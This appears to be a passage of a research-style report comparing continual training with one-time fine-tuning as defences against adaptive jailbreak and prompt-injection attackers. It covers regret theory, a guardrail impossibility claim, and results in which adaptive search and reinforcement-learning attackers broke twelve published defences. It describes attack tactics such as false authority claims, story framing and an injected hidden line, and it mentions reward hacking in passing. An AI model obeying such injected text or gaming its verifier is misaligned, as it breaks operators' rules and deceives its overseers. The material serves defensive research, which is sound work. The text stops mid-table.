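# Continual training versus a single fine-tune for defending deployed language models against adapting attackers

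## What does it mean for an attacker to adapt, and for a defence to keep learning?

Some people try to make public language models misbehave, and developers train the models to resist. The attacks take two main forms. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model break its developer's or operator's rules. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its task. Developers can train a model against both before release and then leave it unchanged, or they can keep training it while people use it.

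*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June 2026, describes a system that updates a deployed model from its own conversations. It makes the case for continual training by claiming that an attacker who adapts produces "a non-stationary distribution that a one-shot fine-tune cannot solve". If this is right, the defence from a single fine-tune starts to lose its value as soon as attackers meet it. Otherwise, operators who never stop training take on extra cost and new risks for protection that one good round could have given them.

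A non-stationary distribution is a stream of inputs whose statistical make-up changes over time, here because attackers change their methods. A one-shot fine-tune is one round of additional training before deployment, after which the weights stay fixed. "One-shot" here does not mean training on a single example. Fallah and colleagues give the sentence as their reason for running an experiment, but the experiment does not test it because it did not include a model fine-tuned once. They compared continually updated models with an unadapted one and with one that stored notes on past attacks in its prompt.

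The argument comes from earlier work on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) and *Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) argue that a defence must keep adapting because new attacks keep appearing. Both object to the assumption that a model becomes static after a single stage of defensive training, which Zhou and Hua call the "one-shot assumption". But Wang and colleagues also saw their defence's performance level off as attacks accumulated, and they suggest that a model might become a lasting defence once it has adapted to a varied enough set of attacks. Their attackers know the classifier's architecture but nothing about the defence, so the attacks arrive one after another without being designed to beat the latest update.

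### A tutor that must not give the answer

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives a harmless example of the problem. A developer tells a model that it is a maths tutor and must help without giving the answer away. A student asks it to solve x² + 2x + 1 = 0 and pleads for just the answer. Replying "x = −1" breaks the developer's rule, but the model can follow the rule and still help by factoring the equation into (x+1)(x+1) = 0 and asking which value of x makes this zero.

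The rule takes precedence because the developer ranks above the user. OpenAI trains its models to trust system messages most, then developers, users and tool outputs, in that order, and to obey a lower source only where it does not conflict with a higher one.

A defence must therefore decline the requests it should decline and answer the rest. If only one of these is measured, a defence can score well while failing at the other. For example, a tutor that refuses to discuss algebra will never reveal an answer. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, saw this effect when they left out the training exercises that penalise needless refusal. Average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, while the score for helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

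Researchers use "compliance" in three senses, so a reported rise in compliance could be good or bad. Fallah and colleagues mean obedience to the operator's rules, so their "defender compliance" is high when attacks fail. Compliance can also mean answering legitimate users. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) measures this by counting how often a model does not refuse benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. In the third sense, which is the bad one, compliance means giving in to an attacker, as when Guo and colleagues warn that models may "comply with malicious requests", or when OpenAI labels a bad reply "Unsafe compliance". The tutor who offers a hint without giving away the answer complies in the first two senses, by obeying the developer and serving the student, but not in the third.

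From here on the word appears only in "benign compliance rate", and the main measures have these meanings:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of attacks, or of attack goals, that succeed within a stated number of attempts |
| Defence success rate | The share of attacked scenarios in which the model keeps every rule it has |
| Harmful-request refusal rate | The share of requests the model should decline that it does decline |
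| Benign compliance rate | The share of legitimate requests that the model answers properly |
| Over-refusal | Declining a legitimate request, often because it resembles a harmful one |
| Forgetting | Loss of performance on earlier attacks or tasks after training on later ones |
| Forward transfer | Improvement on attacks or tasks that the model has not yet trained on |

Not refusing is a weaker standard than answering properly, because a tutor that gives an irrelevant reply to every question never refuses but has a benign compliance rate of zero.

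### What fine-tuning changes

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how likely it is to produce each possible next piece of text. Fine-tuning trains an already capable model further on a narrower body of material, which changes those numbers. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, which lasts for one conversation, a change in the weights affects every later conversation, including those unrelated to the attack that prompted the change.

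In supervised fine-tuning, people or another model supply a target response $y^*$ for each prompt $x$ in advance. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise $\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, the log-probability the model gives that response. For the tutor, the training set would be a list of students' pleas, each paired with a good hint.

Reinforcement learning needs no list of right responses. The model writes its own, a verifier scores them, and training adjusts the weights to raise the expected score,

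$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)],$$

where $R$ is the verifier's reward. The verifier is a program, model or person that judges whether the response kept the rules. This suits a defence that has to learn from new attacks, because nobody must know the ideal reply to a new trick beforehand; it is enough to recognise a bad one. The weakness lies in the verifier. Guo and colleagues describe how models find shortcuts that earn the reward without solving the problem, and for that reason they wrote tasks that a short Python program can grade. A tutor's replies are harder to grade by program than, say, a rule never to print a certain word, since the grader has to tell a generous hint from an answer.

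Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, and it leaves the operator with a complete new copy to store and serve. Low-rank adaptation, the method of *LoRA* (2021), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In the notation of *S-LoRA* (2023), a weight matrix $W$ with $h$ rows and $d$ columns becomes

$$W' = W + AB,$$

where $A$ has $h$ rows and only $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $h$ or $d$. Training touches $A$ and $B$ only. For a matrix 4,096 on each side and $r = 32$, the value that Fallah and colleagues chose, that means 262,144 trainable numbers in place of about 16.8 million, or one sixty-fourth.

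These added weights are the adapter. An operator can swap in a new adapter, or go back to last week's, without replacing the model underneath. CLaaS relies on this. It trains the adapter on one processor while another answers users, and it loads each new version into the running model without a restart. Without an adapter, continual training of a large model would hardly be practical. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) observe in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a frontier model takes so much time and money that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. An adapter reduces the computing cost, but somebody still has to check that the updated model behaves properly.

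### How quickly attackers change

Suppose the student keeps trying. She tells the tutor that she is the teacher and needs to check the answer key. When that fails, she asks for a story in which a character solves the equation aloud. She is adapting within one conversation, over minutes, and she bases each new attempt on the last refusal.

Fallah and colleagues built an attacker that works at this pace. It is a language model that makes up to three attempts per scenario and receives the verifier's verdict and the defender's visible reply after each one. For a model with no defensive updates, the defence success rate was 54.3% against one attempt, 27.2% against three and 16.1% against five. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed.

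More attempts help an attacker even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $T$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^T$; at $p = 0.2$, ten blind repeats give about 89%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that, in initial experiments, an attacker model with ten turns and a record of its own failures did worse than the formula predicts for simply repeating its first turn. In the CLaaS results, the defence fell from 54.3% after one try to 27.2% after three. If every scenario were equally hard, merely repeating the first attempt would lower it further, to about 16%. Scenarios differ in difficulty, which makes blind repetition less productive, so the results are compatible both with an attacker who learns from feedback and with one who just keeps trying.

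The next evening the student opens a new chat, and the tutor has no record of the earlier one. She remembers that the story worked and pastes it in with a new equation. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark for the security of language-model agents, builds this imbalance into its main test. The attacker keeps its feedback for up to 15 rounds, while the defender receives each request with no record of earlier rounds. The score is the fraction of contests in which the attacker succeeds in at least one round.

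Carrying lessons from one conversation to the next matters for the claim about non-stationary distributions. An attacker who starts from nothing in every conversation, however inventive, follows the same procedure each time, so a fixed model keeps meeting the same mix of conversations. The mix changes when attackers reuse what worked, or when the model changes and they respond. CLaaS has the second kind of change, since the defender improves as the attacker works on it. It is less clear whether its attacker also remembers what worked in earlier scenarios. The protocol in the appendix describes feedback within a scenario, but the worked example there mentions successful attacks from similar scenarios.

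Then the student posts her story on a forum. Classmates copy it, somebody improves it, and a website adds it to a collection. As a prank, someone publishes a practice sheet with a hidden line telling any AI tutor that reads it to print the solutions, which turns the jailbreak into a prompt injection. All this takes weeks or months. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traced real jailbreak prompts along the same route and found that they reached websites on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another not to post it in public, where developers might see it.

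The traffic can also grow quickly. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched the software site GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI systems and found 7.0 cases per million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 and 15.4 in September. Not all of these were attacks, and the figures measure volume, not whether the methods changed.

Attacks can change over time without reacting to any particular defence. Piet and colleagues studied jailbreaks from February to December 2023 and found that a detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They assume, however, that attackers either do not know of the detector or do not write prompts to evade it. The detector got worse because the prompts in circulation changed, which is known as drift. An update that keeps up with drift may still fail against somebody who probes the updated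 version. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reserve the word "adaptive" for attackers who change their strategy to counter a defence's design and who spend considerable resources on it. This report uses the word a little more broadly, for any attacker who changes the next attempt based on how the defence responded to earlier ones, with or without much money.

### What counts as training once

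The tutor's developer could collect a thousand known pleas for the answer, fine-tune the tutor on them and stop. Most readers probably picture this kind of training on a fixed list of attacks when they hear "one-shot fine-tune". Nasr and colleagues conclude that such defences fail against adaptive attackers.

The developer could instead have an attacker model generate new attacks during training. In the procedure of Guo and colleagues, the attacker writes a message, tries it on the current version of the defender, checks whether it worked and revises it until its budget runs out. The defender then trains on the final message. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it revises them against a defender that keeps improving. *MAGIC* (2026) trains the attacker as well. That attacker began using strategies that were rare or absent in its starting data and dropped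 others that stopped working as the defender improved.

At the end of such a run, the developer freezes the weights and ships the model. This is a one-shot fine-tune by the definition above, even though the distribution was non-stationary throughout training. The scenarios in the CLaaS experiment come from IH-Challenge, the dataset that Guo and colleagues made for this kind of training.

The developer could also retrain at intervals. Piet and colleagues retrain their detector every week, and Wang and colleagues begin a new stage whenever they have gathered enough examples of new attacks. Each version stays fixed until the next replaces it, so a company that ships a hardened model twice a year could fairly say that it trained each one once, even though it trains repeatedly over several years. Such retraining counts here as continual training with a long interval if the updates change the deployed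 model's weights and use attacks met or discovered since the last update.

Much of the disagreement goes away once people say which of these they mean. If "one-shot" means training on a fixed list of attacks, the claim of Fallah and colleagues is fairly safe. The claim is much bolder if "one-shot" also covers a training run that includes a live attacker, because then it requires that attackers after release will find methods that the attacker in training did not prepare the model for. The claim is not an objection to periodic retraining, which is continual training at a slower pace.

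How quickly a defence must update depends on the attacker. If somebody has noticed the forum trick, a weekly update could reach the tutor before the trick spreads to the websites, which takes 23 days. The update can't help in the chat already in progress, where the student is on her third rewording and the tutor has to respond with its current weights.

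## Can one round of training be enough in principle?

One round of training would be enough if it produced weights that withstand whatever the student tries next and whatever her classmates try after reading about it. We can study when such weights exist by treating the contest as a game in which the developer moves first.

The developer chooses weights $\theta$ and releases the model. Attackers see how it behaves and choose their attacks to suit, so the distribution of attacks depends on the weights. Call it $D(\theta)$. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be 1 if attack $z$ makes the model break a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate after release is then

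$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call the performative risk. Their subject is wider than attacks. A bank that thinks an applicant likely to default charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default likelier, so the prediction helps to produce the data that later test it.

Fine-tuning instead minimises the average of $\ell$ over $D_0$, the attacks that the developer collected before release. A model can have almost no loss on $D_0$ and a high loss on $D(\theta)$, because the two may have few attacks in common. Attackers have good reason to use attacks outside $D_0$, since those in $D_0$ have stopped working.

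Spam filters faced this problem long before language models did. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied a filter that adds up the evidence from each feature of an email and flags the email if the total passes a threshold. Their spammer knows how much each feature counts. For each flagged email, he finds the cheapest changes that would bring the total under the threshold while still selling his product, and he makes them if they cost less than getting through is worth to him. The filter's settings therefore determine how he changes his emails, so a low error rate on past spam doesn't mean the filter will catch what he sends next.

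Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for drifting data let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier, so they do not handle an attacker who adapts to it. They instead worked out the spammer's best response in advance and built a filter against that, which could greatly outperform a standard filter in their spam experiments. The defender still moves only once, though with better information. They also envisaged the two sides taking turns indefinitely. They proved that a simplified version of the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning alone. Finding one is generally intractable, since the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features.

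In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that a spammer knows everything about the filter. They asked instead how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it, and found efficient ways to do so for linear filters. Not knowing the filter may therefore only delay an attacker.

### Where repeated retraining leads

The obvious response to a shifting $D(\theta)$ is to retrain on whatever the current model has provoked, and to keep doing so:

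$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

If a model is already the best one for the data distribution that results from deploying it, retraining returns the same weights. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, and it needs no further training.

Their guarantee requires three conditions. Moving the weights by a distance $d$ must move the distribution by at most $\varepsilon d$. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with curvature of at least some $\gamma$. The gradient of the loss must not change faster than a rate $\beta$. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. In a simulation of loan applicants who adjust their features to please a credit-scoring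 model, retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly.

They also give a small example in which retraining never settles. The model must pick a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared distance to the outcome. The outcome is 0 whenever the model picks ½ or more, and 1 whenever it picks less. Suppose the model starts at 1. The outcome is 0, so retraining moves the model to 0. The outcome then becomes 1, and retraining moves the model back. The loss after every release is 1, while a model that stayed at ½ would lose only ¼ each time. Endless retraining does four times as badly because each update is optimal for the previous distribution but causes a new one on which it does badly.

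None of this transfers directly to a language model. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Stability also doesn't mean safety, because a stable model may fail often if retraining would not improve it. And Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map $D(\cdot)$ stays fixed, so releasing the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. For the tutor, this would mean that students in June attack it exactly as students did in January, with no forum in between. The case for continual training is much stronger where that assumption fails.

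### The argument against "cannot"

Fallah and colleagues claim that a one-shot fine-tune "cannot solve" the distribution that an adapting attacker creates. Against this stands a short argument from game theory. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks open to the attacker and $F(\theta,a)$ the failure rate of weights $\theta$ against attack $a$. Suppose that one training run finds weights $\theta^*$ that come close to

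$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ F(\theta,a),$$

the lowest worst-case failure rate that any weights can achieve. If the worst attack in $\mathcal{A}$ succeeds against $\theta^*$ with probability $v$, every other attack succeeds with probability $v$ or less. Any mixture of them has an average failure rate of at most $v$. The attacker may study the model for a year and change method every day, but as long as each new method belongs to $\mathcal{A}$, the failure rate per attempt never rises above $v$. If $v$ is low enough for the operator, one round has done the job even though the distribution never stopped moving.

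Changes in attacks over time don't by themselves defeat a fixed model, so one round of training could be enough in principle. Whether a particular model fails depends on the attacks and the model.

The first such fact is whether $\mathcal{A}$ covers the attacks the model will face. The bound applies only to attacks in $\mathcal{A}$, so a developer who searched too narrowly has a guarantee about the wrong set. Coverage also depends on what counts as one attack. If the members of $\mathcal{A}$ are single messages, the bound doesn't cover a student who builds up to her request over ten turns. To cover her, $\mathcal{A}$ would have to contain whole conversations, or strategies for conducting them.

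The model also needs enough capacity for one set of weights to resist all the attacks at once and still answer legitimate requests. Needless refusals must therefore count as failures in $F$, and a small model may have no weights that keep $F$ low everywhere.

The argument also holds only if the correct answers stay the same. If they change, a model can become wrong even without an attack.

Within these limits, game theory also indicates what updating could add. A defender who moves second, after attackers have committed themselves, only has to beat the attack in front of it. This can't be harder:

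$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \min_{\theta}\ F(\theta,a)\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ F(\theta,a).$$

The difference between the two sides is how much the defender's guarantee improves by moving second. If the model has room for every defence at once, the difference may be close to zero. If it doesn't, specialising against the current attack helps, but only if the defender updates faster than attackers switch attacks. If attackers switch faster, the defender is moving first again, with weights suited to an attack that is no longer in use.

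### An invented example

Suppose the tutor faces three families of attack. In family A the student claims to be the teacher, in B she asks for a story in which a character solves the equation, and in C she hides the request in a practice sheet. The failure rates below are made up for illustration.

| Training so far | A | B | C | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On A alone | 2% | 40% | 30% | B, at 40% |
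| On A, then naively on B | 25% | 3% | 30% | C, at 30% |
| On A, B and C together | 5% | 6% | 8% | C, at 8% |

The first developer had collected only examples of A. The model fails on 2% of held-out examples of A, the best result in the table, and the developer releases it. Students find that claiming to be a teacher rarely works, so they try stories and succeed 40% of the time. The failure rate has risen from 2% on $D_0$ to 40% on $D(\theta)$, though the weights have not changed.

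The developer now fine-tunes only on stories. The new model fails on just 3% of them, which looks like success if only the latest attack is tested. But the students' best attack is now C, which nobody has trained against and which still works 30% of the time. The teacher trick also works again, 25% of the time, because the second round of training undid much of the first. An operator could avoid this loss by using an existing method to prevent such forgetting. The update lowered the worst case from 40% to 30%, a much smaller improvement than the drop from 40% to 3% on stories would suggest.

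The third developer trained a model once, on all three families together. This model is worse than the first on A and worse than the second on B, but an attacker who knows all the figures can do no better than 8%. The model fine-tuned once therefore beats the model that received an update.

This result is limited because the third developer knew about C beforehand, and Fallah and colleagues doubt that a developer can. The 8% would not apply to a family D that the table left out. The figures are also averages over each family, while an attacker chooses a particular prompt. If one practice sheet in C works nine times out of ten, the attacker will use that one, and the worst case is 90%. If the model stays fixed, that prompt keeps working until somebody changes something else, so updating the model has a clear advantage here.

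Specialists do better when traffic changes independently of the tutor. Suppose that students used only A for the first half of the year and only B for the second. A developer who switched from the first model to the second at the right moment would see failure rates of 2% and then 3%, compared with 5% and then 6% for the third model. Perfect timing therefore lowers the failure rate by three percentage points, but bad timing raises it by far more, since the first model fails on 40% of stories.

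### Why 8% is not the end of it

The minimax bound limits the chance of success per attempt, and attackers rarely stop at one. If each attempt against the third model succeeds with probability 0.08, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.08)^{30}\approx 0.92.$$

With nine attempts, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 10% over 30 attempts, the developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.35%.

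Independence is a strong assumption, and the attacker's real success rate could be lower or higher than the formula predicts. The same attack might always succeed in 8% of scenarios and never in the rest, in which case repeating it thirty times gains nothing. The results of Fallah and colleagues show some of this unevenness, since their defender without updates held out against repeated attempts more often than the formula predicts. But an attacker who varies the attack can do better than the formula. If thirteen attacks each break a different 8% of scenarios, with a little overlap, together they break all of them.

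A developer could count a whole campaign of 30 attempts as a single attack and minimise the worst case over campaigns. The minimax argument would still hold, but the developer would have to reduce the 92% campaign success rate. Under continual training, repeated attempts between updates raise the attacker's chance of success in the same way. Updating can help if the developer notices the early failures and removes the weakness before the thirtieth attempt.

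### Three ways of keeping score

In learning theory, regret is the gap between how well a learner did and how well it could have done. Its definition depends on what the learner faces. At each step $t$ of $T$, the defender uses weights $x_t$ and incurs a loss $f_t(x_t)$.

Static regret compares the defender with the best single choice in hindsight:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t)-\min_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x).$$

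Static regret compares a continual learner with what is in effect an ideal one-shot fine-tune, made with advance knowledge of every attack. Low static regret means the learner has done roughly as well as that fixed model, so it is not evidence against fixed models.

Dynamic regret uses a tougher benchmark, the best choice at each separate step:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{x} f_t(x).$$

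Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, give an example with a large gap between the two benchmarks, the best fixed choice and the best choice at each moment. The loss is $x^2$ in the first half of a period of length $T$ and $x^2-2x$ in the second, so the best choice is 0 at first and 1 afterwards. The best fixed choice is ½, which loses an extra $T/4$ in total. A single change is therefore enough to make the extra loss grow in proportion to time. The gap exists because no single $x$ is good in both halves. If one set of weights resists the old attacks and the new ones equally well, the benchmarks coincide and a fixed model has no extra loss.

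How well an updating learner can do depends on how much the losses change. Besbes and colleagues measure this with a variation budget $V_T$, which caps the sum of the largest changes from each step to the next:

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max_{x}\,|f_t(x)-f_{t-1}(x)|\le V_T.$$

If the budget $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, every method's average regret stays above some positive level, whether or not the method updates. If the budget grows more slowly, a method can bring its average regret toward zero by running an ordinary learning algorithm and restarting it from scratch at fixed intervals. For convex losses and noisy gradients, the best interval is of the order of $(T/V_T)^{2/3}$ steps, and the average regret per step is then of the order of $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$. Over 1,000 steps, ignoring constants, raising the budget from 1 to 8 shortens the best interval from 100 steps to 25 and doubles the average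 regret from about 0.1 to about 0.2.

The procedure requires the budget as an input, and no operator knows it. Yining Wang's *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) later showed how to reach the optimal rate without knowing the budget. Even so, the theory supports updating only when the world changes at a moderate pace, and an attacker may adapt faster than that.

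Neither measure quite fits an attacker who reacts. Both evaluate other weights against the sequence of losses that actually occurred, even though those weights would have met other attacks. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the benchmark as a player who secretly makes different moves while the adversary keeps reacting to the original ones. A learner can even exploit this if some action always provokes the adversary into making every option equally terrible. Repeating that action keeps the learner's regret low, because every alternative looks just as bad.

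They propose policy regret, in which each loss depends on the whole history of play:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)\right]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

The second term is the loss a defender would have incurred by using the same weights $y$ throughout, against the attacks that $y$ itself would have provoked. This is the right comparison for the claim about one-shot fine-tuning. It also means that a fair test of a fixed model needs an attacker who works on that model directly, rather than a replay of attacks written against an updating one.

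The main theorem is discouraging for continual training. For any learner, Arora and colleagues construct an adversary with unlimited memory that makes the learner's policy regret grow in proportion to time. The adversary picks an action the learner might take in the first round and, if the learner takes it, imposes the maximum loss in every later round. The tutor could face a similar problem if its first version gives away the term's answer key, because students would then have the key for the rest of the term and no update could take it back.

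The learner can do better if the adversary reacts only to the learner's last $m$ moves. It can then hold each choice for a block of more than $m$ rounds, judge it by its average loss over the block, and change only at the end. For a choice among a fixed number of options, policy regret then grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the average regret per round goes to zero. For an operator, this means leaving each version in place long enough for attackers to respond before judging it, which is in tension with the wish to update as fast as possible.

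Real attackers may also be less perverse than the one in the theorem. A student, for example, wants the answer and gains nothing from raising regret. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora and others (2018) found settings where doing well on the standard measure of regret means doing badly on policy regret, but they also showed that the two measures do not conflict when the adversary pursues its own interests.

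### When the right answer changes

So far the attacks have changed but the rule has not. The tutor must not give the answer away, whether the request is a direct plea or a story. If $g(x)$ is the correct treatment of input $x$, new attack methods change the inputs but not $g$. A fixed model that had learned $g$ perfectly would therefore handle every attack correctly, including those nobody had thought of when it was trained. No such model exists, because training is imperfect.

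No amount of training beforehand is enough if the policy later changes and the model's input doesn't reflect the change. Suppose the school decides that the tutor may show full solutions once the exam is over. The message "just give me the answer" should then get a hint on Thursday, before the exam is over, and a solution on Friday, after it. A fixed model that receives the same input on both days refuses with the same probability $q$. Its error rate is $1-q$ while refusing is right and at least $q$ afterwards, so on one of the two days it is wrong at least half the time. If the policy keeps changing, every fixed model will eventually be wrong about something.

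A change in the rules requires retraining only if the model cannot see the change in its input. If the developer edits the system message to say that solutions are now allowed, a model that reliably obeys system messages will follow the new rule with its old weights. The difficulty is with rules that exist only in the weights, such as a general sense of which technical details are too dangerous to give out.

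In Fallah and colleagues' experiment, the rules are in the system prompt. The user messages change as the attacker adapts, but the correct behaviour in each scenario stays the same. Nothing in that set-up prevents a fixed model from succeeding.

### The proof that every guardrail has a gap

One published argument appears to settle the question. In May 2026, *IEEE Security & Privacy* published a paper by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST presented it as a proof that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails here include both the filters around a model and the training that makes it refuse. Help Net Security reported the same claim under the headline *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

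Vassilev's version of the argument, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. He shows that any policy that blocks at least one prompt must block infinitely many, since adding a harmless preamble to a bad prompt makes a longer bad prompt. He then takes a number $n$ and considers the statement "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is of length $> n$", where $x$ is one of the blocked prompts. Only finitely many programs have length $n$ or less, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

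A program could search through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until a checker accepts a proof of that statement for some $x$, and then print $x$. Apart from a fixed part, the program only has to store $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 bits for a million. For large $n$, the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits. If it printed $x$, it would be a short program that outputs $x$, and the proved statement would be false. So the search never ends, and the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

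This reasoning about program length is sound, but its relevance to jailbreaks is much less clear. A guardrail can decide whether to block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev also draws $x$ from the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the proof concerns prompts that don't get through. The theorem applies equally to a policy whose only rule is to block every message, even though no prompt can get past it.

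Vassilev offers a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. But a length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a table could in principle list the right decision for each. The table would be impossibly large, and Vassilev himself notes that the Earth lacks the resources to test every prompt, but that is a limit of resources rather than logic. He also assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible adversarial prompts, but one rule can cover any number of prompts. He argues more persuasively, though informally, that human language offers endless ways to disguise an intention and that any practical set of rules will miss some of them.

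*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a tidier result about guardrails that check programs before an AI agent runs them. A guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. Where danger depends on what a program does, no algorithm can be both, because it would have to solve an undecidable problem. Either property is possible alone, since a guardrail can be sound by blocking everything or complete by blocking nothing. This result fits the tutor's problem better, though it too concerns an unlimited range of programs and doesn't show how often a good guardrail would err.

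Even if Vassilev's conclusion is true, it doesn't favour continual training over a single fine-tune. Each version of an updated model is itself a finite system with finite guardrails, so if every such system has a breaking prompt, every version has one too, however long the updates continue. Continual training therefore can't solve the problem either if "solve" means that no prompt ever works. If it means a low failure rate, the existence of a breaking prompt doesn't rule out either method, since a model with one such prompt in a trillion has a very good defence.

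Vassilev does recommend continual updates, on economic grounds. He wants red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to search constantly for new prompts. He wants operators to update the guardrails as those prompts turn up and to limit the damage when one gets through. A prompt that worked against the old guardrails may not work against the new ones, so the attacker has to pay for another search. The aim is to make that search cost more than attackers can afford. Whether an update achieves this depends on how long attackers need to find the next working prompt, which operators can't learn from an incompleteness theorem.

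## How do models trained once hold up against attackers who adapt?

Attackers sometimes need only a few dozen attempts to find a new prompt that works. Meta SecAlign is a version of the Llama 3.3 language model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, and its developers reported that attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues then tested it with an automated attacker that revised its prompts after seeing the model's responses. The attacker succeeded in 96% of scenarios, and in half of those it needed no more than 37 attempts.

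### Twelve defences under attack

Meta SecAlign was one of 12 published defences in the study, which first appeared in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, object that developers usually test a defence with a fixed collection of old attacks or with generic attack software that nobody has adjusted to the defence. For most of the 12 defences, developers had reported attack success rates near zero in such tests.

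| Kind of defence | What it does | Defences | Attack success rate within the adaptive attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markers around untrusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training | Fine-tunes the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Has a separate model flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the others |
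| Secret knowledge | Hides a signal that an attack would disturb | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every test for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The attackers had generous budgets. In the search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote its most promising prompts and could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario, though most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The reinforcement-learning attack allowed 160 attempts per target, in 32 sessions of five, and updated the attacking model's weights during the attack. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

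The automated attackers also had information that a student at a chat window would lack. Some received the method section of the paper describing the defence, a filter's confidence scores, or the probabilities the model gave to particular words. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works, so this is a fair test of the worst case. But knowledge of the defence raised the search attack's success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%.

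People in the competition beat every challenge, even though they could see only what the system did and most of their submissions failed. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. With Prompt Sandwiching defending OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% or 0.3% of submissions succeeded, depending on a model setting.

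Only three of the 12 defences are one-shot fine-tunes of the model under attack. The prompting defences don't change the model's weights, and the filters are separate from it, so their failure is weaker evidence about training. But the three fine-tunes did no better than the rest. Their developers had prepared training examples with hand-written rules and some automated optimisation, hoping the model would generalise to unseen attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed list of attacks failed in the same way. Searching for new attacks inside the training loop did make the classifiers meaningfully more robust, but only against the kinds of attack that the search covered.

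Data Sentinel suggests that searching for attacks during training can also fall short. Its developers fine-tuned a detector with a minimax objective, like the one in the theoretical argument for training once, and reported that it caught almost every attack, including some that adapted to it. The reinforcement-learning attacker did badly at first, but partway through its own training it found a few prompts that partly worked, refined them quickly and eventually got past the detector in every test. One would expect this result if the developers trained the detector against weaker attacks than it faced later.

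The results for models without any added filter or prompt show what fine-tuning on a list of attacks did achieve:

| Model | Success of a standard fixed attack | Success of the search attack, up to 800 queries | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
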